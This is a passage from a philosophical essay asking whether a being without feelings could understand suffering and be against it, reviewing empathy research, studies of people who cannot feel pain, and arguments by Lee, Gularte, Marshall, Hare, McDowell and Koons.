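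Imagination, like testimony, can give people some idea of a feeling they haven't had. The philosopher Olivia Bailey reviews the debate in *Empathy, Sensibility, and the Novelist's Imagination*. According to an old view, imagination can only recombine what experience has supplied. Amy Kind thinks people can imagine much that they haven't experienced through this recombining, which she calls "imaginative scaffolding". Someone who has never tasted a certain fruit might imagine it by combining some of a strawberry's tartness with a banana's sweetness. Julia Langkau applies the idea to emotions. Even if she doesn't care for hockey, she can form a passable idea of what a hockey fan feels by imagining her love of the summer Olympics directed at hockey instead.

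Justin D'Arms doubts that people can imagine their way into the feelings of someone whose temperament differs from their own. A thick-skinned man who laughs easily may be able to predict that a dour colleague will take offence at a joke, but D'Arms thinks it very unlikely that he can make himself feel the offence in imagination. Bailey is more hopeful, because temperament is partly a matter of what people notice. A timid person notices shifting shadows and sharp edges, and a novelist who keeps drawing a bold reader's attention to them may help him see the world somewhat as a timid person does.

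All these methods rely on something the imaginer has already felt. A sheltered person has less to work with than a war correspondent, but she has been frightened and disappointed and can recombine and intensify those feelings. A Vulcan has no love of the Olympics to draw on when imagining a love of hockey. It might compare pain to an alarm it cannot switch off, which captures how pain interrupts and holds attention but not how it hurts.

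Someone who had only ever felt pleasure would be an intermediate case. She could imagine a pleasure fading to nothing, but it is hard to see how she could work out from that what pain is like.

### Humane understanding

In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022), Bailey argues that empathy lets people directly grasp that someone else's emotion makes sense, as well as know how it feels. She calls this grasp "humane understanding" and argues that empathy is its only source. By empathy, she means imagining another's perspective in an emotionally charged way.

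The idea fits the account of emotion in her essay on fiction. A woman who is afraid of a dog sees it as dangerous, and sees the size of its jaws as a reason to fear it. If a friend imagines her situation and becomes a little afraid himself, he sees the jaws as a reason for fear too, so he doesn't have to infer that her fear makes sense.

One might object that the friend only needs to know the woman's reasons for her fear to understand it. A Vulcan could know that the dog is large, that it bit her last year and that bites injure people, and conclude that her fear is appropriate. Similarly, someone with no sense of humour can work out that a pun depends on two meanings of "bank" and that the audience will laugh.

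The objection is less convincing when there are no good reasons for an emotion. Suppose a man on a plane is terrified by mild turbulence, although he knows that flying is safe. A Vulcan that looked for his reasons would find a mistake, and perhaps an evolutionary explanation for it. Another passenger who has been afraid before can imagine the drop and feel how threatening it seems. She can then make sense of his terror without thinking it justified, and her feeling seems to contribute something to this understanding that a list of reasons could not.

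It is less clear that she must feel the fear at the time. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing when a father cries over his daughter, and still see why he is crying. She has presumably loved and lost people herself, so her case suggests that having felt such things before may be enough, which is a weaker requirement than Bailey's. It does not show that a Vulcan could do the same. Feeling something at the time also doesn't guarantee correct understanding, since the friend who becomes afraid of the dog may find out that the woman was angry with its owner.

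Bailey's paper is mainly about why this understanding is valuable to the person who receives it. She argues that people have a deep need to be understood in this way, so empathising with someone is itself a way of caring for her, whether or not it leads to any other help. If she is right, a patient could reasonably feel let down by a Vulcan doctor, even one who gave him the correct dose of morphine. An octopus presumably has no such need, so it would lose nothing if the doctor relieved its pain without empathising with it.

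### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain resemble Mørch's Mary, and researchers can compare them with everyone else. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer tested 12 patients whose nerves had not carried pain signals since birth. None grimaced, pulled away or showed discomfort at prolonged pinpricks, hard pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50 °C.

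*Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) describes tests in which participants judged other people's pain from written descriptions, facial expressions and video clips. The written descriptions included having a tooth drilled without a painkiller and getting a mosquito bite. The clips showed accidents, including a skateboarder falling on his back, a boxer badly straining his ankle and a gymnast dropping from the horizontal bar. Viewers could not see the victims' faces or hear any cries.

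The patients rated the written descriptions much as the comparison group did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. They rated the accidents in the clips significantly lower and less consistently, and found the clips less upsetting. So they could judge pain fairly well when a victim's expression revealed it, but often underrated it when they had to infer it from the injury alone.

The written descriptions contained no faces or cries either, yet the patients did better with them, perhaps because people talk a lot about toothache and mosquito bites. Someone who has never felt either can learn how they rate on a scale from 1 to 10, which is bronze-standard knowledge. But nobody had told the patients how much it hurts to fall off a treadmill in a particular way. A Vulcan that had memorised many descriptions of pain might likewise do well until it met an injury nobody had described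 to it.

Among the patients, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions gave higher ratings of others' pain, both from faces and from accidents. The comparison group showed no such link. The researchers concluded that people can recognise others' pain and empathise with it without having felt pain, but may greatly underestimate it unless they are empathetic enough to make up for their own insensitivity to pain. They contrasted their patients with the hero of Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, who is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilful but unfeeling surgeon.

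Danziger and two other colleagues followed up with brain scans in 2009. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that 13 patients and 13 healthy people watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. The patients showed normal activity in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that many scientists thought observers used to mirror others' pain. According to CORDIS's *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, the researchers had expected less activity there. Since the patients could not feel pain themselves, the researchers suggested that these regions respond to the unpleasant emotional meaning of what someone sees.

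The same regions are active when people grieve or when others exclude them. Jarrett mentions that the patients may have used their own experience of such emotional pain to empathise with physical pain. That would be silver-standard knowledge, and it would explain why the more empathetic patients did better. Brain activity alone can't show that they did this, because a region active in grief may be active for other reasons too.

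This possibility limits what we can infer about Vulcans. The patients had never felt a burn, but they had presumably been sad, lonely and afraid, so their success gives little reason to expect the same of a being without those feelings. The link with emotional empathy rests on only 12 patients, but if it extends to beings without emotions, it hints that a Vulcan would do worse than any of the patients when it saw an injury but no distress.

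### People who are no longer in pain

People who have felt pain can also misjudge it when they are comfortable. In 1996, the economist George Loewenstein described a "hot–cold empathy gap": people who are not experiencing a strong feeling underestimate how much it affects behavior, including their own. Dieters who have just eaten, for example, underestimate how much hunger will influence their later choices. The usual explanation is that memory stores the facts about a feeling better than the feeling itself. A man may remember that his divorce made him more miserable than he had ever been, but he can't bring the misery back at will.

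*What Constitutes Torture?*, published by Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loewenstein in 2011, applies this to a legal question. Legal definitions of torture almost always depend on a judgement of how severe the pain is. In four experiments, people experiencing a mild version of the pain an interrogation method causes were more likely to call the method torture, or unethical, than people who were not in pain.

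The difference could arise because people in pain overestimate the pain of torture, because comfortable people underestimate it, or both. Nordgren and McDonnell later cited the experiments as a case of underestimation. If they are right, officials who decide in a warm office whether prolonged cold counts as torture will tend to set the threshold too high. A Vulcan would always be in those officials' position, but could correct for the error if it knew about it.

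Earlier research often found that people who have been through a hardship are kinder to others who face it. For example, adults who had had acne when they were younger felt more compassion for a teenager with acne. But Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, found that people who had been through a hardship were less kind than others to someone who had failed to cope with it.

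In the first study, 54 people taking part in a "polar plunge" into icy water near Chicago read about Pat, who wanted to take the plunge but could not stand the cold and went home. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the story before their own plunge or within a week after it. In the second study, 135 students judged an employee who became too tired to finish an exhausting memory test. Some students had never taken the test, some had just spent 20 minutes on it, and some had taken it a week earlier. In the third study, 227 Americans read about an unemployed man who gave up looking for work and began selling drugs.

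| Hardship and average rating | Never had it | Having it now | Had it earlier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Icy plunge: compassion for Pat (1–7) | 4.60 | – | 3.54 |
| Memory test: employee's competence (0–100) | 47.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Unemployment: compassion for the man (1–7) | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.36 |

In every row, the people who had been through the hardship and come out of it judged most harshly. Ruttan and colleagues think such people can't recall how hard it was but know they managed, so they wonder why someone else can't. Consistent with this, people who had once been unemployed thought unemployment easier to overcome than either of the other groups did, and this partly accounted for their lower compassion. In a fourth study, people who had endured a hardship judged someone who failed to cope more harshly than inexperienced people did, but judged someone who coped more favourably. In a fifth,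 participants who were asked to predict the results expected experience to make people kinder towards those who fail.

The evidence for a difference between "now" and "earlier" is stronger than the evidence for a difference between "never" and "earlier". The memory test and unemployment studies compared the "earlier" group with the other two groups combined. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between "never" and "earlier" would not be statistically significant on its own in either study. The difference between "now" and "earlier" is larger, as the hot–cold gap would lead us to expect. The plunge study did compare "never" with "earlier" directly and found a fairly large effect, but its "never" group was waiting to jump into freezing water and may already have been dreading it.

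These results are evidence against the idea that having had a feeling is enough for compassion towards others who have it. They don't show that someone could do without feelings altogether. The people who had never done a polar plunge had been cold before, and those who had never been unemployed had presumably known rejection and worry. They could use those experiences to imagine the hardship, and they had no memory of coping with it that might lead them to judge someone who didn't cope.

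## Whether fully understanding suffering means being against it

People who had once been unemployed were hard on a man who gave up looking for work, perhaps because they no longer remembered how bad unemployment had felt. A sadist, by contrast, may know exactly how his victim's pain feels and enjoy it for that reason. If such a person is possible, then someone can understand suffering without being against it, and a Vulcan that somehow learned everything about the octopus's pain might still have no wish to relieve it. Philosophers have offered several arguments that connect understanding suffering more closely with being against it, and the rest of this section goes through four of them premise by premise.

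### Knowing that pain is bad

Many philosophers accept a principle, going back to David Hume, that descriptive facts alone can never establish that something is good, bad or obligatory. Andrew Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, argues that some experiences are exceptions. He invites doubters to heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it, and ask whether anyone having exactly that experience would be having a bad one.

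Lee defends his view as a starting point and does not claim he can prove it to a determined sceptic.

1. The pain of a burn is bad at least partly because of how it feels.
2. So nothing could feel exactly like that without being bad.
3. Someone who knows how the burn feels knows all she needs to know to see this.
4. So anyone who knows what the pain of a burn is like is in a position to know that it is bad.

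By "bad" Lee means bad in itself and to some degree, so a painful injection can still be worth having.

One objection to the first premise is that people enjoy the burn of a chilli or a rough massage. Lee replies that these experiences are good because of how they feel overall, so the feeling still determines their value. Another objection is that pain is bad because we dislike it, whatever it feels like. Lee asks how the dislike is related to the feeling. If we dislike pain because it hurts, then the hurting still explains the badness, by way of the dislike. If pain hurts because we dislike it, the hurting can still be what makes pain bad, even though the dislike explains the hurting. The objection succeeds only if someone could have exactly the experience of a torture victim, not dislike it, and be none the worse for it, which Lee finds very hard to imagine.

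A critic of the second premise might say that pain only represents something as bad, just as an experience of a red tomato represents a tomato that may not be there. Lee answers by imagining someone whom a demon has made hallucinate all her life. When she finds out, she may conclude that she never saw a real tomato, but she will hardly conclude that nothing bad happened to her when she was in pain.

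One objection to the third premise is that some people who know how pain feels deny that it is bad. Lee replies that people can fail to know what they are in a position to know, as when philosophers deny that tables exist. He also describes a "hedonic invert", whose burns hurt as much as anyone's but who concludes from how they feel that they are good. Philosophers have argued that a perfectly rational person could think it permissible to kill for fun, but Lee knows of nobody who has argued that an invert could be perfectly rational. He thinks this is because the invert draws his conclusion from the knowledge that refutes it. But if a man called burns good and left his hand on a hot skillet, most of us would doubt that they hurt him. The case may instead seem absurd only because hurting involves wanting the pain to stop.

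The sadist hates his own burns, so he is not an invert. He may also agree that his victim's burns are bad and inflict them for that reason. Lee takes no position on whether the badness of an experience gives anyone a reason to prevent it, so his argument does not imply that the sadist must care.

The argument also makes experiencing pain sufficient for knowing that pain is bad, but it doesn't make it necessary. One person can know that it is raining by getting wet, and another can know it because the first person told them. A Vulcan could therefore accept everything that Lee's thesis strictly implies and still hope to learn that pain is bad in some other way.

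### The all-understanding sadist

In 2023 the philosopher Louis Gularte argued that no sadist could both understand exactly how his victims feel and enjoy their suffering more the better he understands it. His example of such a sadist is an idealised version of the Roman emperor Caligula.

1. Fully understanding that someone else is suffering requires representing her suffering experientially, by means of an experience like hers.
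2. Anyone who represents suffering in this way, and takes any attitude to it for what it is in itself, can only be against it.
3. So anyone who fully understands someone else's suffering can only be against it, if he takes any such attitude at all.

Gularte uses "fully" to mean that the person's grasp cannot be improved. He supports the first premise with Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. Suppose she sees a blue sky, goes back to her room and forgets how it looked. She has lost something that a vivid memory of the sky would restore. Gularte thinks she also lacks it whenever she could call up that memory but isn't doing so.

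Gularte extends this to other people by imagining the biblical Job biting into an unpleasantly soft apple while two friends think about him. Eliphaz remembers the texture vividly and adds the verbal thought that Job is having an experience like that. Bildad uses the remembered texture itself to represent Job's experience, as readers do when they are absorbed in a biography. Gularte ranks Bildad's understanding higher because someone could have Eliphaz's thought while barely grasping that other people have experiences.

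This demanding standard implies that a doctor who gets migraines understands her patient's migraine less well once she starts writing the prescription. An exhausted nurse who sees why a father is crying but feels nothing would also lack full understanding. Some philosophers, including Chalmers, think that people have lasting concepts of their experiences and can use them when they aren't having those experiences. Gularte grants that most purposes require less than full understanding, and that readers who doubt the first premise can treat his conclusion as conditional on it.

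Gularte's case for the second premise begins with a person's own suffering. He counts an experience as suffering only if, as a whole, it is emotionally unpleasant to some degree, so a physical pain that someone enjoys may not qualify. He also thinks that valuing something involves feeling positive about it in at least some circumstances. To value her grief for what it is in itself, a widow would have to feel good about it while it was fully present to her. But feeling good about it would make her whole experience less unpleasant, so it would no longer be quite the grief she set out to value. Feeling neutral about it would have the same effect. Being against it would not, because grief already includes an aversion to itself.

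Caligula faces the same difficulty with Job. If he represents Job's misery by having an equally miserable experience, his delight makes that experience less miserable. It then represents a milder suffering than Job's, so Caligula isn't really enjoying Job's suffering as it is.

One might reply that Caligula could keep his picture of Job's misery separate from his enjoyment of it, as people do when they laugh about a terrible holiday. Gularte answers that two feelings in one unified mind both affect how that mind feels overall. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle what Caligula's experience represents. A representation can be less unpleasant than the thing it represents, as a faint memory of a severe toothache is. If part of Caligula's experience can represent Job's misery accurately, it doesn't matter that another part is delight.

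Gularte therefore needs the overall tone of Caligula's mind to match that of Job's. But a mind has only one overall tone at a time, so on this view nobody could fully understand two people at once if one was suffering mildly and the other severely. A nurse deciding which of them to treat first would have to understand each in turn and compare them from memory.

Caligula could also share Job's misery for a minute, be against it while he shares it, and spend the rest of the hour gloating over what he remembers. On Gularte's view he doesn't fully understand Job while he gloats, but he lacks only the shared feeling, which he can get back at will, and he may still understand Job better than most kind people do. The argument also allows that he could value Job's suffering as a means to something else, such as revenge. So even if both premises are true, they rule out only a sadist who savours suffering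 for its own sake while fully understanding it, and most real cruelty doesn't require that.

Gularte's larger aim is to show that suffering is objectively bad. To do this, he adds the premise that a state of affairs is objectively bad if everyone who fully understood it would be disposed to be against it for what it is in itself. He thinks many moral sceptics would accept this premise, because they deny only that anything could meet its condition. Their usual example is a Caligula who understands everything, so even the narrow impossibility Gularte argues for would matter to them.

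### Being in touch with another's pain

In his 2018 book, Colin Marshall compares compassion with perception. He uses "compassion" more narrowly than most people do. *Empathy vs. Compassion* (Bollen and Marshall, 2024) defines it as a feeling that matches another's and directs attention and motivation towards them. If Akhil has a headache, Berit has compassion for him when his headache pains her and she wants to get rid of it. Someone who wanted to relieve the headache but wasn't pained by it would not have compassion in this sense. Berit wouldn't have it either if Akhil were pretending, even if her distress were sincere.

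In Marshall's main example, Rahman and Rupert are out walking when they see a wombat struggling to free its injured leg from a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, and he feels moved to help. Rupert steps back and watches with cool curiosity. Marshall thinks Rupert is missing part of what is in front of him because he is not "in touch" with the wombat's pain. On Marshall's account, someone is in touch with a property of a thing when she meets three conditions.

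- The thing has the property.
- Her experience presents the thing to her.
- Her experience of that thing reveals the property to her.

The third condition is the subtle one. Suppose a woman can see colours only on the tip of her nose, which is as red as the rose across the room. She can see the rose and knows what its colour looks like, but she isn't in touch with the rose's redness, because she sees that colour only on her nose. Marshall's argument runs roughly as follows.

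1. Being in touch with things is a way of grasping reality that nothing else can replace.
2. Rahman's compassion puts him in touch with the wombat's pain.
3. Nobody can be in touch with that pain without such compassion, and anyone whose feelings have their proper effect on her actions will then help.
4. So anyone whose feelings work properly, and who does not help, is missing an irreplaceable grasp of reality.

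To support the first premise, Marshall imagines a blind woman, Leila, who knows the layout of a studio and can picture it accurately. He compares her with a second version of Leila, who can perceive the layout by listening for echoes. Even if all he wanted were to grasp the world around him, he would rather be the second Leila. One reviewer objects that this preference may not be widely shared, and that Marshall doesn't fully explain why the second Leila is better off, since he does not claim that her beliefs are better justified. Another points out that being acutely aware of the number of blades of grass on one's lawn might also be a kind of knowledge, but few people have much reason to want it. Being in touch with suffering seems more important than that because suffering matters morally. If so, Marshall can't easily use the importance of being in touch with suffering to explain why anyone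 should care about morality.

The second premise raises the question of how Rahman's feeling could match the wombat's, since his leg doesn't hurt. Marshall draws on a theory that treats pain as a kind of command. The wombat's pain amounts to "Stop this!", about the injury in its leg, and Rahman's distress amounts to the same command about the same leg. But commands are neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious how having one could get reality right. Marshall replies that a command can be accurate as part of a description, as in the thought that heeding the wombat's pain would mean getting rid of *that*.

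This reply creates a problem for the third premise. Marshall also imagines Ruphurt, who sees the wombat and feels excruciating pain just like the wombat's in his own leg, though he knows his leg is healthy. Marshall says that Ruphurt is out of touch because he finds the pain in his leg and not in the wombat, as the woman finds red in her nose. But if a thought can connect Rahman's distress to the wombat, the thought "This is how it feels to the wombat" could do the same for Ruphurt's pain. Ruphurt would then grasp the pain at least as well as Rahman does, and he might still walk away, hoping his leg would stop hurting.

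Marshall can answer the ordinary sadist, whose pleasure doesn't match his victim's pain and so can't put him in touch with it. He has less to say to a sadist with Ruphurt's gift. Another difficult case is a person offered an imaginary drug that would let her feel compassion but stop her from acting on it. She would be as much in touch as Rahman without having to open traps, so Marshall needs a further reason for her to refuse it.

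It is also uncertain how often people have the state Marshall describes. He cites brain scans in which feeling pain and witnessing it activate some of the same areas. Later work, including a 2016 study by Krishnan and colleagues, found that the two produce distinguishable patterns of activity and share little circuitry. This doesn't settle the question, because states with different patterns could still both be unpleasant, and Rahman's distress doesn't have to feel like an injured leg. A bigger problem is that the feelings that lead people to help are often slightly pleasant, according to studies such as Genevsky and Knutson's of small online loans (2015). A pleasant feeling doesn't match agony, so if most helpers feel something like warm concern, they are out of touch too. Bollen and Marshall do allow that mere imitations of compassion can have some moral value.

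A further difficulty arises when many individuals suffer. Marshall suggests that a person could feel compassion for many at once if her feelings shrank in proportion, just as objects look smaller from a distance. It is hard to imagine someone having thousands of tiny pains, each matching and revealing a different individual's suffering. Marshall also concedes that humans could never be in touch with everyone affected by some of their actions.

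### Taking on another's preferences

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare tied understanding to preference rather than to feeling or perception. He held that we cannot fully know what another person prefers without forming an equally strong preference about what should happen to us if we were in that person's place, with that person's preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard later named this "conditional reflection". For example, if Rupert fully knew how much a trapped man wanted to be free, Rupert would want just as much to be freed if he were that man.

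Hare used the principle to argue for a form of utilitarianism on which the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, illustrates the argument with a professor who wants to cycle to his office. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4. Two students, John and Mary, are already waiting for him and would rather he drove, and their preferences have strengths of 3 and 2.

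1. If the professor fully knows the students' preferences, he is against cycling with strength 3 for the case where he is John, and with strength 2 for the case where he is Mary.
2. A moral judgement about what he should do has to apply to all situations like this one, whichever position he occupies.
3. So he must weigh the three preferences together, which gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1.
4. So, if he makes a moral judgement at all, he must judge that he ought to drive.

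Hare thought the principle behind the first step was true because of what "I" means. To think of someone as "I" is already, in part, to side with that person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* tests this with the example of Napoleon. On Hare's view, someone who supposes she is Napoleon must, other things being equal, want Napoleon to win at Waterloo in that imagined case. It seems more natural that imagining what it was like to be Napoleon would leave her ambivalent about the battle.

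Rabinowicz gives the example of a woman who knows that she would want to hurt people if she were a sadist, but does not want that preference to be satisfied, because she thinks it would be corrupt. He suggests that the principle needs some qualification, and that it may be a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about the word "I". The exception matters little for suffering, since hardly anyone thinks that a burned man's wish for relief is corrupt. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, also finds a problem in Hare's argument and defends a more restricted one, which limits moral judgements but does not lead to utilitarianism by itself.

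G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed a gap in the third step. The professor's wish to cycle is about the actual situation, while his new preferences are about imaginary situations in which he is John or Mary. He can cycle today without frustrating either of those new preferences, so they don't conflict with his wish. Hare's solution was to extend one preference to all the situations and see whether it survived. This works for two people but not for three. The professor's 4 outweighs John's 3 in one imaginary situation and Mary's 2 in the other, so the students' combined 5 is never weighed against it.

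Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that the professor should instead change his preferences as little as possible until they are the same for every position. If he measures the change as ordinary geometric distance, he ends up with the average, (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, and he should drive. Other measures can give different answers. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, minimizing geometric distance yields the average, +1, but minimizing the total size of the changes yields 0. Rabinowicz says he is puzzled that utilitarianism, which is indifferent to fairness, should depend on a measure that gives extra weight to the largest changes.

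Zeno Vendler thought the gap was an illusion. When the professor imagines being John, he imagines the same situation from another point of view, so the preferences do conflict. Rabinowicz answers that this undermines the first step. People care about what happens to them in imaginary situations because they care about themselves, and it is unclear whether this concern extends to situations in which they are simply somebody else.

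Under Hare's principle, if Caligula fully understands Job's suffering, he must strongly prefer not to be tortured if he were Job, a preference he probably had already. The principle doesn't require him to have any preference about what should happen to Job while he remains emperor. He would acquire one only by asking what he ought to do, and Hare accepted that people can decline to ask. So on Hare's view, a sadist could fully understand his victim's suffering, as long as he never made a sincere moral judgement about what he was doing.

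### Pain that nobody minds

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, report feeling pain but don't mind it. Philosophers have often cited lobotomy patients as another example, but Kahane notes in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that those patients may not have been completely indifferent to their pain. Most philosophers agree that pain which nobody minds isn't bad. Many have inferred that ordinary pain is bad only because we want it to stop, not because of how it feels. If they are right, Lee is wrong, since someone could know exactly how a burn felt without learning from that whether it was bad.

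Kahane thinks this inference overlooks that people can feel dislike. On his view, suffering is having a sensation and disliking it, and the whole state is bad because of how it feels. He mentions a patient with roughly the opposite of asymbolia, who reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. The patient wanted to avoid the feeling but could not describe its quality, location or intensity at all. He seems to have felt the unpleasantness with little or none of the sensation. Kahane adds that nobody has shown that a patient who doesn't mind pain has the same total experience as someone in agony.

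Lee restricts his claim to pains that hurt, which is fair if Kahane is right. Gularte's argument is about emotional unpleasantness, which asymbolic pain seems to lack. Hare distinguished pain from suffering, which includes a desire to escape it. Someone with asymbolia has no such desire, so an observer has none to take on.

Marshall's view has a stranger implication in this case. Suppose Rahman winces when he sees a woman with asymbolia rest her hand on a hot stove. His distress matches nothing she feels, so it isn't compassion in Marshall's sense, and he is no more in touch with her than Rupert would be. He should still pull her hand away because the stove is burning it, even though she isn't suffering.

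### Whether suffering is bad in itself

Lee, Gularte and Marshall all conclude that some suffering is bad whatever anyone's attitude to it. Delon, in *Strangers to ourselves*, doubts that anyone can know this. He draws on Friedrich Nietzsche, whom he reads as holding that suffering can be valuable as part of a compelling story of achievement against resistance. A mountaineer may regard a freezing night on a ledge as part of what made her climb worth doing, and not just as something she had to endure to reach the summit. The value of that night would then depend on what came before and after it, so nobody could tell its value just from how the night felt.

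Delon also questions how people could have found out that suffering is bad in itself. Evolution would have led us to think so whether or not it was true, because animals that avoid injury leave more offspring. Defenders of the belief reply that we can notice that a pain is bad by attending to it, without relying on evolution. Delon doubts that attention is so reliable. People sincerely misreport their own motives, predict badly what will make them happy, and learn from their culture to enjoy the burn of chillies. Even if they can observe how a pain feels, he argues, judging it to be bad is an interpretation. He concludes that the belief is unjustified, though it could still be true.

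Lee replies that the evolutionary argument works only if pain could conceivably feel just as it does and not be bad, which he denies. He adds that his thesis is about what follows from how pain feels, not how reliably people introspect. That second reply is of limited help, because people who were bad at telling how they felt would also be bad at drawing the right conclusions from it. But Delon's examples are mostly of motives, forecasts and mild or mixed sensations, so they give little reason to think that a woman with her hand on a hot skillet might be mistaken about whether the pain is awful. And someone who has learned to enjoy chillies probably no longer has the same total experience as someone who hates them.

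Gularte can accept the mountaineer's case, because his argument concerns attitudes to suffering for what it is in itself, and she values her night on the ledge for its place in a larger whole. A Nietzschean would more likely reject his final premise and deny that even universal opposition to something would make it objectively bad. The case is a bigger problem for Marshall. Nietzsche complained that compassion strips suffering of what is personal to the sufferer, and if Rahman watched the mountaineer shivering, he might be in touch with how cold she was and want to end an ordeal that she would choose again. Hare's principle handles the case best, because an observer who fully knew her preferences would take on her preference for carrying on.

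Nietzsche's view is less comforting when the sufferer is a wombat. Delon quotes a passage in which Nietzsche says that people of deep feeling have always pitied animals, because animals suffer and cannot find meaning in their suffering. A wombat in a trap cannot see its pain as part of achieving something, and as far as anyone knows, neither can an octopus with a torn arm.

### A being that has never suffered

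A philosophical Vulcan doesn't know how pain feels, so it can't learn that pain is bad in the way Lee describes. It might still learn this from people who do know how pain feels, as someone who can't follow a proof can learn from mathematicians that a theorem is true. Lee suggests in passing that someone who thinks of pain only as whatever injuries cause and animals avoid arguably couldn't work out by reflection that it is bad. In other work, Kahane argues that anyone who doesn't know how pain feels isn't in a position to know that it is bad. That seems too strong if it rules out learning from others, because nearly everyone who has been in pain agrees that it is bad, and their agreement is decent evidence.

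The Vulcan would still be in the odd position of knowing only secondhand that suffering is bad, like someone who knows from reviews that a film is moving. Lee thinks people who know what an experience is like can usually tell roughly how good or bad it is. The Vulcan would have to ask how bad each injury is, and the octopus couldn't answer.

By Gularte's standard, the Vulcan never fully understands suffering, because it has no unpleasant experience with which to represent it. So it isn't a counterexample to his argument, even though it can't be against suffering in his sense, which requires a disposition to feel something negative. It might still sincerely judge that suffering is bad. Gularte allows that people who feel nothing could make such judgements, though he wouldn't call this valuing, and Chalmers thinks such judgements could move a Vulcan to act.

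Marshall would have to say that the Vulcan, like Rupert, is out of touch with the wombat's pain. But a Vulcan that judged the pain to be bad might open the trap, while Rupert only watches. Marshall can allow for this difference, because he claims that all bad people lack an irreplaceable grasp of reality, not that everyone who lacks it is bad. His argument would then imply that the Vulcan is missing something valuable, but not that it is cruel.

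Hare's principle is the most promising for a being without affect, because it requires preferences and a Vulcan has goals. A Vulcan that fully knew how strongly the octopus preferred the chamber with the painkiller would want relief just as strongly for the case in which it was the octopus. Hare once wrote that someone hasn't fully represented another person's situation unless he feels her preference as intensely as she does, which would exclude the Vulcan. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people have many preferences they never feel, so Hare could perhaps have dropped this requirement.

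A deeper obstacle is that the principle depends on concern for oneself. Hare thought it pointless to ask what should happen to him if he were a stove, because he couldn't care what happened to him then. If Kant was right that a being without pleasure or displeasure would be indifferent to everything, a Vulcan might find it just as pointless to ask what should happen to it if it were an octopus.

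## Using moral concepts without the emotions behind them

A Vulcan might find it pointless to ask what should happen to it if it were an octopus, and still learn to call people cruel. If it saw a boy drop a live octopus into boiling water to watch it writhe, the Vulcan could remember that people call such acts cruel. It would be harder for the Vulcan to judge an act unlike any it had heard about, and philosophers disagree about whether a being without emotions could do so. Psychological studies of people whose emotions are reduced or damaged give some idea of the answer, though none of these people is much like a Vulcan.

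### Whether cruel acts share a pattern

Philosophers divide moral concepts into "thin" ones, such as good and wrong, and "thick" ones, which also describe what they evaluate. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* gives "treacherous", "rude", "cruel" and "honest" as examples of thick concepts. Non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts, usually want to split a thick concept into a description and an attitude. "Cruel" might combine the description "causes suffering for fun" with hostility to whatever fits it. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that on this view someone could master the description without making the evaluation. A Vulcan could then apply the concept using only the description.

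In a 1981 essay, the philosopher John McDowell doubted that moral concepts can always be separated into a factual description and an attitude toward what is described. Koons (2001) quotes the central passages, which make roughly this point, in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*.

1. If "cruel" splits into a description and an attitude, an outsider could learn the description alone. She could then predict which new acts people would call cruel without even trying to make sense of why they mind about such acts.
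2. To do this, she would need a pattern, visible in non-moral terms, that cruel acts share and other acts lack.
3. There may be no such pattern. Two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-moral way, but it doesn't follow that all cruel acts are alike in some non-moral way.
4. So she may be unable to carry the word to new cases, however many examples she has memorised, unless she understands the concern that groups them together.

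Philosophers call the class of cruel acts "shapeless" at the non-moral level, meaning that its members share no non-moral feature that sets them apart from other acts. Suppose a girl pulls the legs off a crab, a guard tells a prisoner that his pardon has arrived when it hasn't, and a whole class agrees to skip a boy's birthday party. All three acts are cruel, but the first is an injury, the second is a false statement, and the third is staying away from a party. A vet who removes a crab's crushed leg moves her hands much as the girl does, but she isn't cruel.

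These examples form no physical pattern, but they look more alike psychologically. Each causes suffering, and the people responsible either enjoy it or don't care. A Vulcan can know facts about suffering, so it could often recognize cruelty by the rule that cruelty is causing suffering for no good reason. McDowell's defenders can answer that deciding what counts as a "good reason" is itself an evaluation. A coach who makes a tired runner do one more lap may be cruel, or may be giving her what she asked for, and the rule doesn't settle which. The Vulcan could probably classify most cases with the rule but would be unsure about the ones that people argue over.

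### Needing the concept or needing the emotion

Koons accepts that cruelty may be shapeless but denies that emotion is needed to grasp it. He compares cruelty with belief. An endless variety of machines might have states that count as beliefs but share nothing else, yet nobody needs any particular emotion to apply the word "belief". Koons concludes that shapelessness shows only that people must have a concept to apply it, not what they must feel to acquire it.

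The comparison is somewhat weak, because everyone who uses the word "belief" has beliefs. Perhaps people must have had the states a concept is about in order to use it, and for cruelty those would include suffering. Koons also mentions an argument by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about scientific concepts, which avoids this difficulty. Tides, falling apples and the orbits of moons look unrelated to someone who lacks the concept of gravity, and she can learn that concept without being like the things it describes.

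Koons also points to people who apply moral concepts without sharing the concerns behind them. Koons describes Robert Harris, who killed for thrills, as knowing that what he was doing was wrong but not caring. Koons adds examples from the philosopher Michael Stocker, including successful scam artists and interrogators, and a psychopath who used his sensitive awareness of a prison psychologist to manipulate him. Unlike the idealised sadist, who understands his victims completely, these people only have to understand others well enough to get what they want.

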